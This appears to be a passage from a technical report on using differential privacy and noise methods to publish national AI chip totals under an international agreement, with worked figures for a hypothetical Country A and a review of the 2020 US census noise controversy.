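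The third option is to treat any two national totals up to 50,000 apart as neighbours. This needs no cap on site size, because the guarantee covers the total regardless of how many sites contribute to it. The 50,000 figure, called the protected difference, is a policy choice. Country A might base it on the smallest change that would affect a rival's military planning. The noise depends only on the ratio of the protected difference to ε, so hiding 50,000 at ε = 1 requires the same amount of noise as hiding 100,000 at ε = 2. Readers need to see both numbers, because a state can make its protection sound stronger by quoting only one.

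This noise does little to protect individual sites if Country A also publishes regional figures. Country A could add separate Laplace noise with a scale of 50,000 to each region, which at ε = 1 would hide any combination of regional changes adding up to 50,000 or less. The small northern operator could then subtract its own 100,000 from the noisy figure for North to estimate its neighbour's compute, with a standard deviation of 71,000. In about 83 per cent of reports, the estimate would be within 15 per cent (90,000) of the true 600,000, closer than Country A's p-percent rule allows. The operator could not tell which reports those were, but it would still know its competitor's rough size. The regional figures would also add up to a less accurate national total, with a standard deviation of 122,000.

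### Why the ordinary definition reveals totals

Dwork and colleagues describe the goal of differential privacy as learning about "the population as a whole" while protecting individual contributors. In their example, an attacker knows that Alice smokes. If a study finds a strong link between smoking and lung disease, the attacker will conclude that Alice is at high risk. They do not count this as a breach of Alice's privacy, because the attacker would have drawn the same conclusion if the study had left her out.

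That argument does not reassure a government that wants to keep the total itself secret. Zhang and colleagues write that differential privacy "does not aim to protect population-level information".

In principle, Country A could extend the site-level guarantee to all ten sites by setting ε to 0.1 for each, which would make the combined limit for removing all of them 1. The scale of the noise would then be 6,000,000, three times the true total. Dwork and colleagues point out that noise this large is unavoidable. If ε is much smaller than one divided by the number of records, any two datasets of that size produce almost the same outputs, so the published figure is useless.

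Correlated data causes a further problem, because removing a record does not remove its traces from the other records. Partly for this reason, *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Kifer and Machanavajjhala, 2011) argues that no method can provide both privacy and useful results without some assumption about how the data arose.

Suppose Country A's five southern operators buy chips through a single state programme, so that whenever one adds 10,000 chips, the others do too. Country A adds Laplace noise with a scale of 10,000 to its total, enough to hide one such purchase at ε = 1. A rival that knows about the programme can look for a change of 50,000 in the total. The noisy figure can then shift the rival's odds that the purchase happened by a factor of up to e⁵, or 148, rather than 2.7. The formal guarantee still holds, because it compares datasets in which only one operator's figure differs.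 But these operators' figures always change together, so the guarantee does not protect the purchase that an operator wanted to hide.

Defenders of differential privacy can reply, as with Alice, that the rival learned this from the other four operators. That reply is fair when someone is deciding whether to take part in a survey, but it is weaker for a compute report, because chip purchases in one country probably move together in response to export rules, government budgets and new chip releases. A protected difference for the national total avoids this problem because it covers any change of up to 50,000 in the total, whichever sites cause it.

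### Protection that depends on distance

Treating nearby totals as neighbours is an example of a more general approach. As *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) recounts, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues argued in 2013 that the difficulty of telling two databases apart should sometimes depend on the values in them, rather than on how many records differ. Their definition replaces ε with ε multiplied by a distance, d:

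Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

The designer chooses how to measure the distance d. *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) notes that ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which d is the number of rows that differ. For a national total, d could be the gap between two totals divided by 50,000. Laplace noise with a scale of 50,000 then satisfies the definition at ε = 1, so Country A would publish the same noisy figure as before. The advantage is that the definition also describes the protection for totals more than 50,000 apart.

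| Gap between two possible totals | Largest factor by which a report can shift the odds |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 7.4 |
| 250,000 | 148 |
| 1,000,000 | about 485 million |

This approach does not protect large secrets. If a government has let rivals believe it holds twice its real stock, its first report would expose the bluff. Keeping a gap of 1,000,000 in doubt at ε = 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 1,414,000, and nobody would learn much from the published figure.

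A fixed distance also affects countries unequally. Noise of 71,000 chips is a small error for Country A but a very large one for a country that holds 100,000. Webb and colleagues found a similar range of sizes among businesses and suggest measuring distance between the square roots of the values. Suppose this scale gives a site of 100,000 chips a margin of 15,000, or 15 per cent. A site of 600,000 then gets a margin of about 36,000, or 6 per cent.

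This protects a site's size but not its existence, which is sensible if anyone can see the building. Laplace noise wide enough for a margin of 36,000 has a standard deviation of about 51,000 at ε = 1, compared with 849,000 for hiding the site's presence. However, a competitor may learn the size to within several per cent. Instead of using a fixed Laplace scale, the basic version of Webb and colleagues' method varies the amount of noise with the true data, so the agency cannot reveal exactly how accurate a figure is. They add a second procedure for answering further questions, with noise whose size is safe to publish. A treaty would need something similar, because rivals cannot use a noisy total to judge compliance unless they know how noisy it is.

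### Protecting a property of the whole dataset

Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings start with the secret to be protected. A hospital, for example, might be willing to publish research about its patients but want to hide what fraction of them have a certain disease. Under attribute privacy, the data owner lists the possible values of the secret, specifies which pairs of values readers must not be able to tell apart, and makes assumptions about how the data arose. For each pair, the published result must be nearly as likely under one value as under the other, to within the usual e^ε and δ.

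The sensitivity then measures how much the expected result changes when the secret changes. Zhang and colleagues also take credit for any uncertainty that the result already contains. If V is the variance of the result once the secret is fixed, the Gaussian noise needs a variance of only

σ² = (Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε)² − V

If V is large enough, no added noise is needed. If Country A publishes its chip total and that total is also the secret, V is zero and the formula gives the standard Gaussian noise of 265,000, so attribute privacy does not reduce the noise needed.

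The error already present in a related figure could reduce the amount of noise a country needs to add. Suppose Country A publishes an estimate of its chips based on electricity use, which typically misses the true total by 200,000. To reach an ε of 1, it would need to add noise with a standard deviation of only 174,000. But a rival with detailed power records might be able to predict the estimate's error. Only the added noise would then protect the total, and the real ε would be about 1.5.

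Attribute privacy's guarantee therefore depends on what the reader already knows. It also assumes that records are independent draws from a common distribution, which is unlikely for ten data centres that a government and a few companies planned together. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) offers a related definition that needs fewer assumptions. The designer must know how the data are distributed for each value of the secret, but does not have to model every other attribute.

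Country A also needs to choose its list of secrets carefully, because Zhang and colleagues protect every pair on the list. If it listed every possible total, the noise would have to hide the gap between the smallest and the largest. Pufferfish, the broader framework they build on, lets the owner choose which pairs to protect. Country A could then protect only pairs of totals no more than 50,000 apart, which would make 50,000 the protected difference again.

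### Noise for a few very large sites

Statistical agencies have to publish totals dominated by a few large companies, so they have looked for noise that preserves those companies' contributions without revealing them exactly. In a 1998 paper, Evans, Zayatz and Slanta proposed what is now an established method, in which the agency multiplies each business's figure by a random factor before calculating any totals. The factor might be near 0.9 or 1.1, so every figure changes by roughly 10 per cent. All the published tables use the altered figures, so their totals add up.

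This method puts the most noise where a single business dominates. If Country A randomly raised or lowered each site's figure by exactly 10 per cent, the standard deviation would be about 61,000 for North, or 8.7 per cent of the region's total. In South, where the changes to the five equal sites partly cancel out, it would be 22,000, or 4.5 per cent. The national total would have a standard deviation of about 82,000, close to that of the Laplace noise for a protected difference of 50,000.

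But the method has no equivalent of ε. Seeman, Sexton and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, object that it provides no formal guarantee and can reveal some facts about large contributors with certainty. Suppose the published figure for North is 750,000 and the small operator knows that no factor changes a site by more than 10 per cent. The operator can be certain that its neighbour holds between 582,000 and 733,000, whereas with Laplace noise it could not completely rule out any value.

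Seeman and colleagues propose per-record differential privacy, which lets larger records lose more privacy. The agency publishes a rule that gives the privacy loss for a record of any size, so each company can look up its own loss without anyone else learning it. They measure this loss by ρ, which equals Δ²/(2σ²) for Gaussian noise. To apply the rule, the agency splits each large record into pieces no bigger than a threshold and adds enough noise to hide one piece. A record split into k pieces has k² times the privacy loss of a record in one piece.

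With a threshold of 100,000 and ρ = 1, Country A would add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 71,000. The loss would be 1 for each of its seven sites of 100,000, and 9, 16 and 36 for the sites of 300,000, 400,000 and 600,000. The largest site is more than eight times the standard deviation of the noise, so the noise would not hide it from a rival that knew every other site's size.

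The method did well in tests on data with many contributors. On simulated data with a few extreme values, Seeman and colleagues got a median error of 10 per cent at ρ = 1, and fewer than 1 per cent of records lost more than the basic amount of privacy. They also tried it on synthetic business records from the Census Bureau, in groups of at least 100 workplaces in the same county and industry. Splitting gave far smaller errors than capping the large workplaces and adding ordinary noise, which gave errors above 5 per cent for most payroll and employment totals even with the most generous of three caps.

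Country A looks quite different from those test groups. Three of its ten sites, which hold 65 per cent of its chips, would lose more privacy than the basic amount. Seeman and colleagues suggest that society may expect less privacy for large organisations than for small ones. That may be true of a supermarket chain, but a government would probably want the strongest protection for its largest military cluster.

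*Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (Finley, Caruso and colleagues, 2024) proposes two ways to make the privacy loss grow more slowly with company size. In one example of the problem, the agency splits records at ten employees, and a company with 10,000 employees has a million times the loss of a company with five. The agency can instead add Gaussian noise to a compressed version of the total, such as its fourth root, and then convert the result back. Or it can add noise with much fatter tails than Gaussian noise, so that the possible outputs with and without a large company still overlap.

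In the same example, the fourth-root method reduces the largest company's loss to 12.5, but the added noise makes this improvement less impressive. The method's variance formula implies a standard deviation of about 8,800 employees on a total of 10,070, compared with only seven for the splitting method.

Finley and colleagues made a fairer comparison on about 323,000 simulated business records. Fat-tailed noise lowered the greatest privacy loss for any business compared with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation. Compressing the total did worse, and the logarithmic version gave errors above 10 per cent for at least three quarters of the totals, even among the largest. The researchers set the noise using the medians of the confidential data, which a real agency could not do without using some of its privacy budget to find them.

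The slower growth leaves smaller contributors with less protection, as Country A illustrates. The table compares Laplace noise with one of the paper's fat-tailed distributions, under which privacy loss grows with the square root of a site's size. Both have a standard deviation of 71,000, and each entry is the ε for hiding a site's presence.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Laplace noise | Fat-tailed noise |
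|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 300,000 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| 400,000 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 600,000 | 12.0 | 9.6 |

The two largest sites gain protection, though at a privacy loss of 9.6 a report could still shift a rival's odds by a factor of about 15,000. The other eight sites lose protection. Fat-tailed noise is more useful when the largest contributor is thousands of times the size of a typical one, as in business data, than when it is six times the size, as here.

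US agencies have had to stop developing these methods for now. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research and Federal Data Systems* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's order of 4 June took effect immediately and covers every data product from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The Census Bureau's *Data Privacy on Businesses & the Economy* still offers webinars on its plans to use modern noise methods for economic data, under a notice that the information is out of date. An American compute report from another department would probably fall outside the order, but its designers could not cite current practice at the country's main statistical agency.

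Leaving the regional figures out of Country A's public report would protect the largest sites better than any of these methods. A competitor that saw only a noisy national total would need good estimates of the other nine sites to work out the size of the largest one.

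## Keeping the protection over many reports

Country A has to file its total twenty times, and a rival can combine the reports. Suppose the true total stays at 2,000,000 for five years and Country A adds fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 50,000 each quarter. Positive and negative errors partly cancel in an average, so the standard deviation falls to 25,000 for the average of four reports and to about 11,000 for the average of all twenty.

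This is a serious loss if Country A wants to hide differences of 50,000. A rival that considers two totals 50,000 apart equally likely could pick the right one 69 per cent of the time after one report and about 99 per cent of the time after twenty. A growing stock would be harder to estimate, but a rival that knew the growth was steady could still fit a straight line through the twenty figures and estimate the latest total with a standard deviation of about 22,000. Averaging also helps inspectors look for violations, but Country A cannot publish figures that only inspectors can average.

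Researchers have used averaging against the method that protects counts in TableBuilder, an online tool that lets people make their own tables from the Australian census. TableBuilder adds a small random error to each count, and it always gives the same error to a count of the same people, so repeating a question reveals nothing new. Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, got around this by splitting the group they wanted to count. To count the residents of a suburb, for example, an attacker can ask for the number under 30 and the number aged 30 or over, then add the answers. Splitting the ages differently gives the same true total, but the two groups now contain different people and so get different errors. The attacker repeats this with many different splits and averages the totals.

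Asghar and Kaafar thought it unethical to attack the live census, so they ran the attack on test data through an interface to the same algorithm. With errors of up to 2 in either direction, the attack used 200 splits per count and recovered all 107 counts in one column exactly, including small ones that the tool had replaced with zero. With errors of up to 5, it used 250 splits per count and recovered about 93 per cent of the age counts in an extract from US census data. Asghar and Kaafar conclude that the noise has to grow with the square root of the number of answers.

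Breakdowns in a compute report would also let rivals average out some of the noise. Suppose Country A publishes its national total, three regional figures and four figures for different generations of chip, each with separate noise that has a standard deviation of 50,000. A rival can add up each breakdown to get two more estimates of the national total in the same quarter. The best weighted average of the three estimates has a standard deviation of about 40,000.

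### Adding up the privacy loss

Composition is the rule for combining privacy loss over several releases, and its basic form adds the values of ε. Twenty reports with Laplace noise at ε = 1 have a combined ε of 20, so they could shift a rival's odds by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. That worst case would need all twenty noise draws to be as revealing as possible. A typical set of twenty would shift the odds between two totals 50,000 apart by a factor of about 1,600, which is still enough for the rival to tell which total is right.

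A privacy budget is the total privacy loss allowed across all releases. If Country A wants a combined ε of 1, each report can have an ε of only 0.05. The scale of the Laplace noise then rises from 50,000 to 1,000,000 and its standard deviation to about 1,414,000, which is too much noise for the reports to be useful.

*Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) gives a tighter way to add up privacy loss over many reports. It starts from the privacy loss of an actual report, which is the logarithm of the factor by which the report shifts the odds. This loss depends on the noise drawn, and with Gaussian noise it follows a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, where ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). Seeman and colleagues also use ρ as their measure.

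Bun and Steinke's definition, zero-concentrated differential privacy, requires the loss to be no more spread out than this curve. The values of ρ add up over several independent reports. A large loss in one report is often offset by a small or negative loss in another, and the definition accounts for this, unlike basic composition.

With Δ = 50,000 and σ = 50,000, each of Country A's reports has ρ = 0.5, and twenty together have ρ = 10. To keep the combined ρ at 0.5, Country A has to multiply σ by the square root of 20, to about 224,000. A rival who analysed all twenty reports perfectly would then again choose the right total 69 per cent of the time.

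It would be a mistake to conclude that Gaussian noise needs only 224,000 where Laplace noise needs 1,414,000, because the two guarantees are different. Bun and Steinke show that a guarantee of ρ implies ordinary differential privacy with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

For ρ = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, ε is about 5.8, or about 4.9 when calculated exactly for Gaussian noise. If Country A used Laplace noise for twenty reports with a combined ε of 4.9, the noise in each report would need a standard deviation of about 290,000. Gaussian noise therefore reduces the standard deviation by a little under a quarter. The rest of the apparent reduction comes from accepting a weaker guarantee.

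### Counting changes instead of totals

Drawing fresh noise every quarter makes no use of the fact that most of the chips in one report were already in the last one. A national total is a running sum that starts with the opening stock, adds every later arrival and subtracts every retirement. Two papers from 2010 showed how to publish such a sum many times with much less noise. *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a website where people report flu symptoms and health officials follow the running count. One visit affects every later count, but the published series should look almost the same whether or not the visit happened. Chan, Shi and Song wrote *Private and Continual Release of Statistics* (2010) with websites that publish constantly updated statistics in mind.

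Their solution, the binary-tree mechanism, would work like this for Country A:

1. Treat the opening stock as an arrival in the first quarter, and record the net change in every later quarter.
2. Add up the net changes in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 quarters.
3. Add noise to each block's sum once, and keep the result.
4. For each report, add together the fewest noisy blocks that cover the period so far.

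The fifteenth report, for example, combines four blocks: quarters 1 to 8, 9 to 12, 13 to 14, and 15. The sixteenth needs only the block for quarters 1 to 16.

A purchase in the first quarter affects all twenty totals but at most five blocks. With Gaussian noise and ρ = 0.5, each block therefore needs a standard deviation of 50,000 × √5, or about 112,000. A report that uses four blocks contains four separate noise draws, so its standard deviation is 224,000, the same as if we had added fresh noise to each total. The typical error over all twenty reports is about 162,000, so the tree helps on average but not in the worst quarter. It helps more with Laplace noise at a combined ε of 1, where it halves the worst standard deviation to about 707,000, but this is still 35 per cent of Country A's total.

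The accuracy also varies from report to report for reasons unrelated to chips. The noise in Country A's fifteenth report would have twice the standard deviation of the noise in its sixteenth. Fichtenberger, Henzinger and Upadhyay object to this unevenness in *Constant matters* (2022). In their example, whether a smartwatch sends a heart patient's emergency signal could depend on which step the count has reached.

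The square-root factorisation spreads the noise more smoothly. Country A would draw one Gaussian noise value each quarter and keep all the past draws. The noise in a report would be the latest draw, plus 1/2 of the previous one, 3/8 of the one before, 5/16 of the one before that, and so on. The weights start at 1 and are multiplied by 1/2, then 3/4, then 5/6, then 7/8, and so on.

The weights are chosen so that applying them twice gives an ordinary running sum. The method first calculates a weighted sum of the net changes for each quarter, giving full weight to the latest change, 1/2 to the one before, 3/8 to the one before that, and so on. It then combines those sums using the same weights. The total weight is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for a change from one quarter ago and 3/8 + 1/4 + 3/8 = 1 for a change from two quarters ago. Every past change counts exactly once, as it should in a national total.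 The method adds noise between the two steps, so the noise passes through the weights only once. The method gets its name from taking the square root of the table of ones that represents a running sum.

The squares of the weights determine the amount of noise, and they add up to about 2.016 over twenty quarters. A change of 50,000 moves the first set of weighted sums by a combined 50,000 × √2.016, or 71,000, so each draw must have that standard deviation for ρ = 0.5. The first report contains one draw, and by the last report the accumulated draws have a standard deviation of 71,000 × √2.016, or about 101,000, less than half the 224,000 required with fresh noise.

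*Normalized Square Root* (Henzinger, Kalinin and Upadhyay, 2025) improves on this slightly by rescaling the weights so that a change in any quarter has the same effect on the weighted sums. This would bring Country A's worst report down to about 90,000. The paper's lower bound implies that no factorisation could get it much below 85,000.

These methods were built for much longer series. If Country A published 1,000 daily reports with the same protection, fresh noise would need a standard deviation of about 1,580,000, compared with 474,000 for the tree's worst report and 163,000 for the square-root method's. Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026) proved in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* that, for very long series, no method's largest error can grow more slowly than the tree's. At twenty reports, the growth rate hardly matters, and the best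 method depends on the fixed factor that such proofs leave out.

### Which purchases each method hides

Part of the square-root method's advantage comes from protecting less than fresh noise does. Dwork and colleagues' flu website needs only what they call event-level privacy, which hides one visit. User-level privacy would hide everything one person ever did on the site. The tree and square-root figures above are event-level. The event is one quarter's net change, and the guarantee covers any difference of up to 50,000 in it.

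| Method (total ρ = 0.5) | First report | Fifteenth | Twentieth | Two histories are protected if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | 224,000 | 224,000 | 224,000 | their totals are within 50,000 in every report |
| Binary tree | 112,000 | 224,000 | 158,000 | only one quarter's net change differs, by up to 50,000 |
| Square-root factorisation | 71,000 | 98,000 | 101,000 | only one quarter's net change differs, by up to 50,000 |

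All three methods protect a secret 50,000 chips that Country A held from the start and never moved. Even if a rival knew that the stock was constant and analysed all twenty reports, its best estimate would have a standard deviation of 50,000 whether Country A used fresh noise or the square-root method.

Fresh noise and the event-level methods differ when chips arrive and later leave. Suppose 50,000 chips arrive on loan and leave five quarters later. They affect only five totals, so under fresh noise the privacy loss is ρ = 0.125, a quarter of the budget. Under the event-level methods, the arrival and departure count as two events. Bun and Steinke show that the loss from k events can be up to k² times the loss from one, so the general limit for two is ρ = 2. With the square-root weights, the actual loss is only about 0.56, but a chain of loans and returns would increase it.

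The square-root method also makes growth easier to see. The noise in the change between two consecutive reports has a standard deviation of 316,000 with fresh noise and about 80,000 with the square-root method. If Country A added 200,000 chips in one quarter, the square-root reports would probably show a clear rise, while fresh noise would usually hide it. People who want to follow trends would welcome this, but it would also make it harder for a government to conceal a military build-up.

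None of the methods hides a long programme. An operator that adds 50,000 chips in each of four quarters ends up with 200,000 more, and the limit on the privacy loss can rise to 16 times the original, or ρ = 8. To protect a whole programme, Country A would have to set the protected difference at the programme's full size, here 200,000 chips, which would quadruple the noise.

### Reusing the same noise

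If a country's total never changed, it could avoid the averaging problem by drawing its noise once and adding the same amount to every report. A rival would learn no more from twenty copies of the same noisy figure than from one. Country A could use a standard deviation of 50,000 and still keep its total privacy loss to ρ = 0.5. Two statistical agencies reuse noise in a similar way, although their data do change.

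Since 2003, the US Census Bureau has published the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which report hiring, employment and pay. *Dynamically consistent noise infusion and partially synthetic data as confidentiality protection measures* (Abowd, Gittings and colleagues, 2012) describes how the bureau multiplies every workplace's figures by a random factor, as Evans, Zayatz and Slanta proposed in 1998. Unlike in the 1998 method, each workplace keeps its factor permanently, including when the bureau revises old figures.

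Abowd and colleagues chose a permanent factor partly so that economists could trust the trends. If a workplace's figures are always 8 per cent too high, its growth rate is exactly right. For net job growth, the bureau calculates the growth rate from the true data and then applies it to the distorted employment level.

If a country multiplies its national total by the same factor in every report, a rival may be able to work out the true totals. Suppose Country A always uses a factor of 1.08. When its true total rises from 1,900,000 to 2,000,000, the published total rises from 2,052,000 to 2,160,000, an increase of 108,000. If satellite photographs and company announcements show that the only change was one new site of 100,000, the rival can divide 108,000 by 100,000 to find the factor. It can then divide each published total by 1.08 to get the true total for every quarter.

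Adding a constant amount instead of multiplying would avoid this leak, because the rival could not work out the level from a known change. But the published figures would still show the exact change in every quarter, so the protection for a purchase would have no finite ε. Anyone who learned a single true total could also work out the constant, and with it all twenty true figures. Giving each site its own permanent factor helps only slightly. If no factor changes a site by more than 10 per cent, the new site will add between 90,000 and 110,000 to the published total.

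In Australia's cell-key method, as Asghar and Kaafar explain it, the noise depends on the set of contributors. Every person in the census data has a permanent random key. When someone asks for a count, the software combines the keys of everyone counted into one number and uses it to look up an error in a table prepared in advance. The same set of people always produces the same error, but adding or removing one person usually changes it.

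The errors have a fixed maximum, which limits the formal protection. *On the connection between the ABS perturbation methodology and differential privacy* (Sadeghi and Chien, 2023) calculates ε and δ for a single count. An extreme error can sometimes prove that a person is in the data, so δ cannot fall below the probability of the largest error, however large ε is. For errors of up to 11 with a variance of 10, the minimum δ is about 3 in 10,000. The calculation does not cover the combined privacy loss from many counts, which the averaging attack exploits.

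For a compute report, each site would have its own key. While the same ten sites report, the noise stays the same, so any growth at those sites shows up exactly. When a site opens or closes, the noise changes. This would happen often with a low reporting threshold. Under the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, which counts clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, a small university cluster would open or close almost every quarter. Each time, the national total would barely change but would get a new error, and rivals could average out the errors.

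Reused noise therefore suits a figure that a country repeats without change, such as an old total reprinted in an annual summary. It does not protect a stock that changes between reports. The square-root method falls between full reuse and entirely fresh noise, because it carries part of each old draw forward but adds a new one every quarter.

### Setting and spending the budget

Dwork and colleagues call choosing ε "a social question" and say they usually think of values between 0.01 and about 1.1. The US Census Bureau's choice of privacy budget for its 2020 population figures became part of a public dispute. For business data, Webb and colleagues want policymakers to be able to decide how much more a large establishment may reveal than a small one.

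The states in an AI agreement would probably have to negotiate the budget. Each would want strong protection for its own figures and accurate figures from everyone else, so a common rule looks more realistic than letting each state choose. The rule would need to fix the protected difference, the total ρ, the number of reports and the kind of change protected. If any of these were left out, a state could weaken or strengthen its protection without appearing to break the rule. Unlike TableBuilder, which has to answer whatever its users ask, a treaty can set the number of releases in advance.

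Renewing the budget every year allows much smaller errors, but the privacy loss still adds up because a rival can combine reports from different years. If Country A got a new ρ of 0.5 each year, it would need to spread each allowance over only four reports, and fresh noise of 100,000 would be enough. After five years, the total privacy loss would be ρ = 2.5, equivalent to an ε of about 14 by Bun and Steinke's formula. If the true total stayed constant, the average of the twenty reports would have a standard deviation of about 22,000.

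Renewal is easier to defend when old information loses its value. Bairaktari and colleagues mention work on "privacy expiration", in which the protection for each piece of data weakens as the data ages. This might suit a purchase of chips that the country has since scrapped, but not a large cluster that has been running since the first report, because its size is still worth keeping secret.

Extending the agreement adds less privacy loss under the square-root method than with fresh noise. If the parties add another five years and Country A continues with the same noise, the maximum loss for one quarter's net change rises only from ρ = 0.5 to about 0.56, because the weights on old changes have become small. With fresh noise, the twenty additional reports would double the loss to 1. The standard deviation of the fortieth report under the square-root method is about 106,000.

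Revisions also use up the budget. If Country A corrected every report once and drew fresh noise each time, it would make forty releases. Holding the total at ρ = 0.5 would then require noise with a standard deviation of 316,000. Reusing the original noise would use less of the budget but reveal the exact size of each correction to anyone who compared the two versions. Country A would do better to give the inspectorate the exact correction and include it in the next quarter's net change. The public record for the earlier quarter would stay wrong, but probably by a small amount compared with the noise.

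Adding breakdowns uses more of the privacy budget. A hidden purchase of 50,000 could fall entirely within one region, so a regional table with separate noise for each region uses as much of the budget as a national total with the same noise. Publishing a national total, a regional table and a table by chip generation every quarter would make sixty releases in five years, and fresh noise would need a standard deviation of 387,000 for every figure.

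Country A could give the national total priority by assigning it 80 per cent of the privacy budget and each table 10 per cent. The noise in the national figure would have a standard deviation of 250,000. For each regional figure, the standard deviation would be about 707,000, slightly more than North's entire total of 700,000.

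## What happened when the US census published noisy figures

The 2020 US census is the best-documented test so far of whether people who depend on official figures will accept deliberate noise in them. States use the figures to draw electoral districts, and agencies use them to distribute federal money, so people can lose votes or funding because of errors. The Census Bureau had also made random changes to earlier censuses. From 1990 to 2010 it relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges the details of similar households in different places, but it kept the swapping rate secret and most users took little notice. For 2020 it switched to differential privacy and published the exact strength of the protection. Two lawsuits followed, and in June 2026 the Bureau's parent department banned noise altogether.

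### The attack on the 2010 tables

The Bureau gave up swapping after its own staff attacked the published 2010 census figures. They did this by solving equations, as a reader could with the five brewery totals, but on a national scale. The Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people, or nearly 500 per person. Many described a single census block, the smallest area in the census, which may have only a few residents.

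The attack had five steps:

1. Take a selection of the published tables for each block and for each tract, a larger area made up of many blocks.
2. Treat every published count as an equation. If a table shows three women aged 30 to 34 in a block, the block's records must include exactly three.
3. Have a computer find a set of individual records that satisfies all the equations. Each record gives a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, but no name.
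4. Look for a person of the same sex and age in the same block in commercial databases, and attach that person's name.
5. Compare the named records with the confidential census answers to see which are right.

John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, gave the results to a court in 2021. The reconstructed records matched the confidential ones exactly for 46 per cent of the population, or 71 per cent allowing ages to be off by a year. The commercial databases supplied names for 138 million records, and the names were correct for 52 million of them, or 17 per cent of the population. When the staff used the Bureau's own names and addresses, to imitate an attacker with near-perfect information, the number of correct names rose to 179 million.

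University of Minnesota demographers Ruggles and Van Riper (2022) objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* that the Bureau's experiment had no control group. Many blocks hold dozens of people, so a guess of "woman, 34" will often match somebody by chance. Ruggles and Van Riper filled simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, and about 53 per cent matched a real resident. When they then gave everyone the most common race and ethnicity in the block, about 41 per cent matched on every characteristic, not far below the Bureau's 46 per cent.

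The Bureau's team replied with a harder test in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023). They looked at people whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common one in their block, so guessing the most common answer is always wrong. The team also restricted the test to blocks where an attacker can prove from the published tables alone that the reconstruction is perfect. These make up 70 per cent of all blocks and contain 97 million people. The attack inferred the race and ethnicity of the 3.4 million people in these blocks who differed from the most common answer, with 95 per cent accuracy.

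This reply answers the objection, but for a much smaller group than the first results suggested. Those 3.4 million people are about 1 per cent of the population, and chance probably explains much of the 46 per cent match rate. Ruggles remains unconvinced, and told The Center Square, a news service, that the Bureau's claims about the weakness of swapping were "laughably exaggerated".

*Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, a blog post by Ted, a privacy consultant, says the Bureau also chose differential privacy because, of the several ways it tried to stop the attack, this one kept the statistics most useful. Users, however, compared the results with the 2010 census, not with the other methods that stopped the attack.

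### How the TopDown algorithm works

The Bureau called its program TopDown because it starts with the whole country and works down to single blocks. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method. For the redistricting data, the figures that states use to draw districts, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Sort the people in each area into 2,016 categories, one for every combination of housing type, adult or child, Hispanic or not, and race.
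2. Count people in these categories, and in broader groups such as all adults, for the nation and for every state, county, tract and block. Add whole-number noise with a bell-shaped distribution to each count.
3. Find a national table that fits the noisy national counts as closely as possible, contains no negative numbers and consists of whole numbers.
4. Do the same for the states, with the extra condition that they add up to the national table. Repeat for counties, tracts and blocks, making each level add up to the one above.
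5. Turn the block tables into a list of artificial person records, and produce every published table from that list.

The Bureau exempted three kinds of figures from the noise: the total population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of group quarters, such as prisons and student halls, in each block. State populations had to be exact because they determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. Block populations had been exact under swapping but now contained noise, and many users noticed that change most.

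In June 2021 the Bureau set the final privacy budget for the redistricting data at ε = 19.61, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for housing. It had released demonstration data at 12.2 that April, and raised the budget after users complained about accuracy. The final figure is about eighteen times the top of the range that Dwork and colleagues usually consider. Taken literally, an ε of 17.14 means the published tables could shift an attacker's odds about one person by a factor of up to 28 million.

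In practice the protection is better than that suggests. The 17.14 covers every count at every level of geography, and the worst case would require all of them to reveal something about the same person. In the concentrated measure from the last section, it equals ρ = 2.56, about five times Country A's limit for twenty reports. Abowd, Adams and colleagues found that these settings defended against their reconstruction attack. But the case for the 2020 system depends as much on that experiment as on the formal guarantee.

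### Errors from the noise and errors from tidying up

Errors from the noise average out when users combine many areas. But the requirements that no figure be negative and that totals add up push some figures consistently up and others consistently down.

In an invented example, a county has 100 blocks. Ninety have no members of a small ethnic group, and the other ten have 45 each, so the true total is 450. The Bureau adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each block's count. The table shows the average result at each stage, assuming that the county total must stay exact.

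| Stage | Each of the 90 empty blocks | Each of the 10 other blocks | County total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 0 | 45 | 450 |
| After adding noise | 0 | 45 | 450 |
| After replacing negatives with zero | 2 | 45 | 630 |
| After the closest fit to a total of 450 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 450 |

Replacing negative numbers with zero adds about 180 people who don't exist, because half of the empty blocks get positive noise and negative noise no longer offsets it. Forcing the total back to 450 removes most of them, but also takes 4.5 people from each block where the group lives. The group then looks 10 per cent smaller in its own neighbourhoods and appears in places where it has no members. More data would not help, because the same error occurs in every county of this kind.

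The Center Square reports that an analysis by the National Conference of State Legislatures found the census method tends to raise rural counts and lower urban ones, which fits this pattern. Critics had claimed the opposite, that the method favoured cities and the Democrats who do well there.

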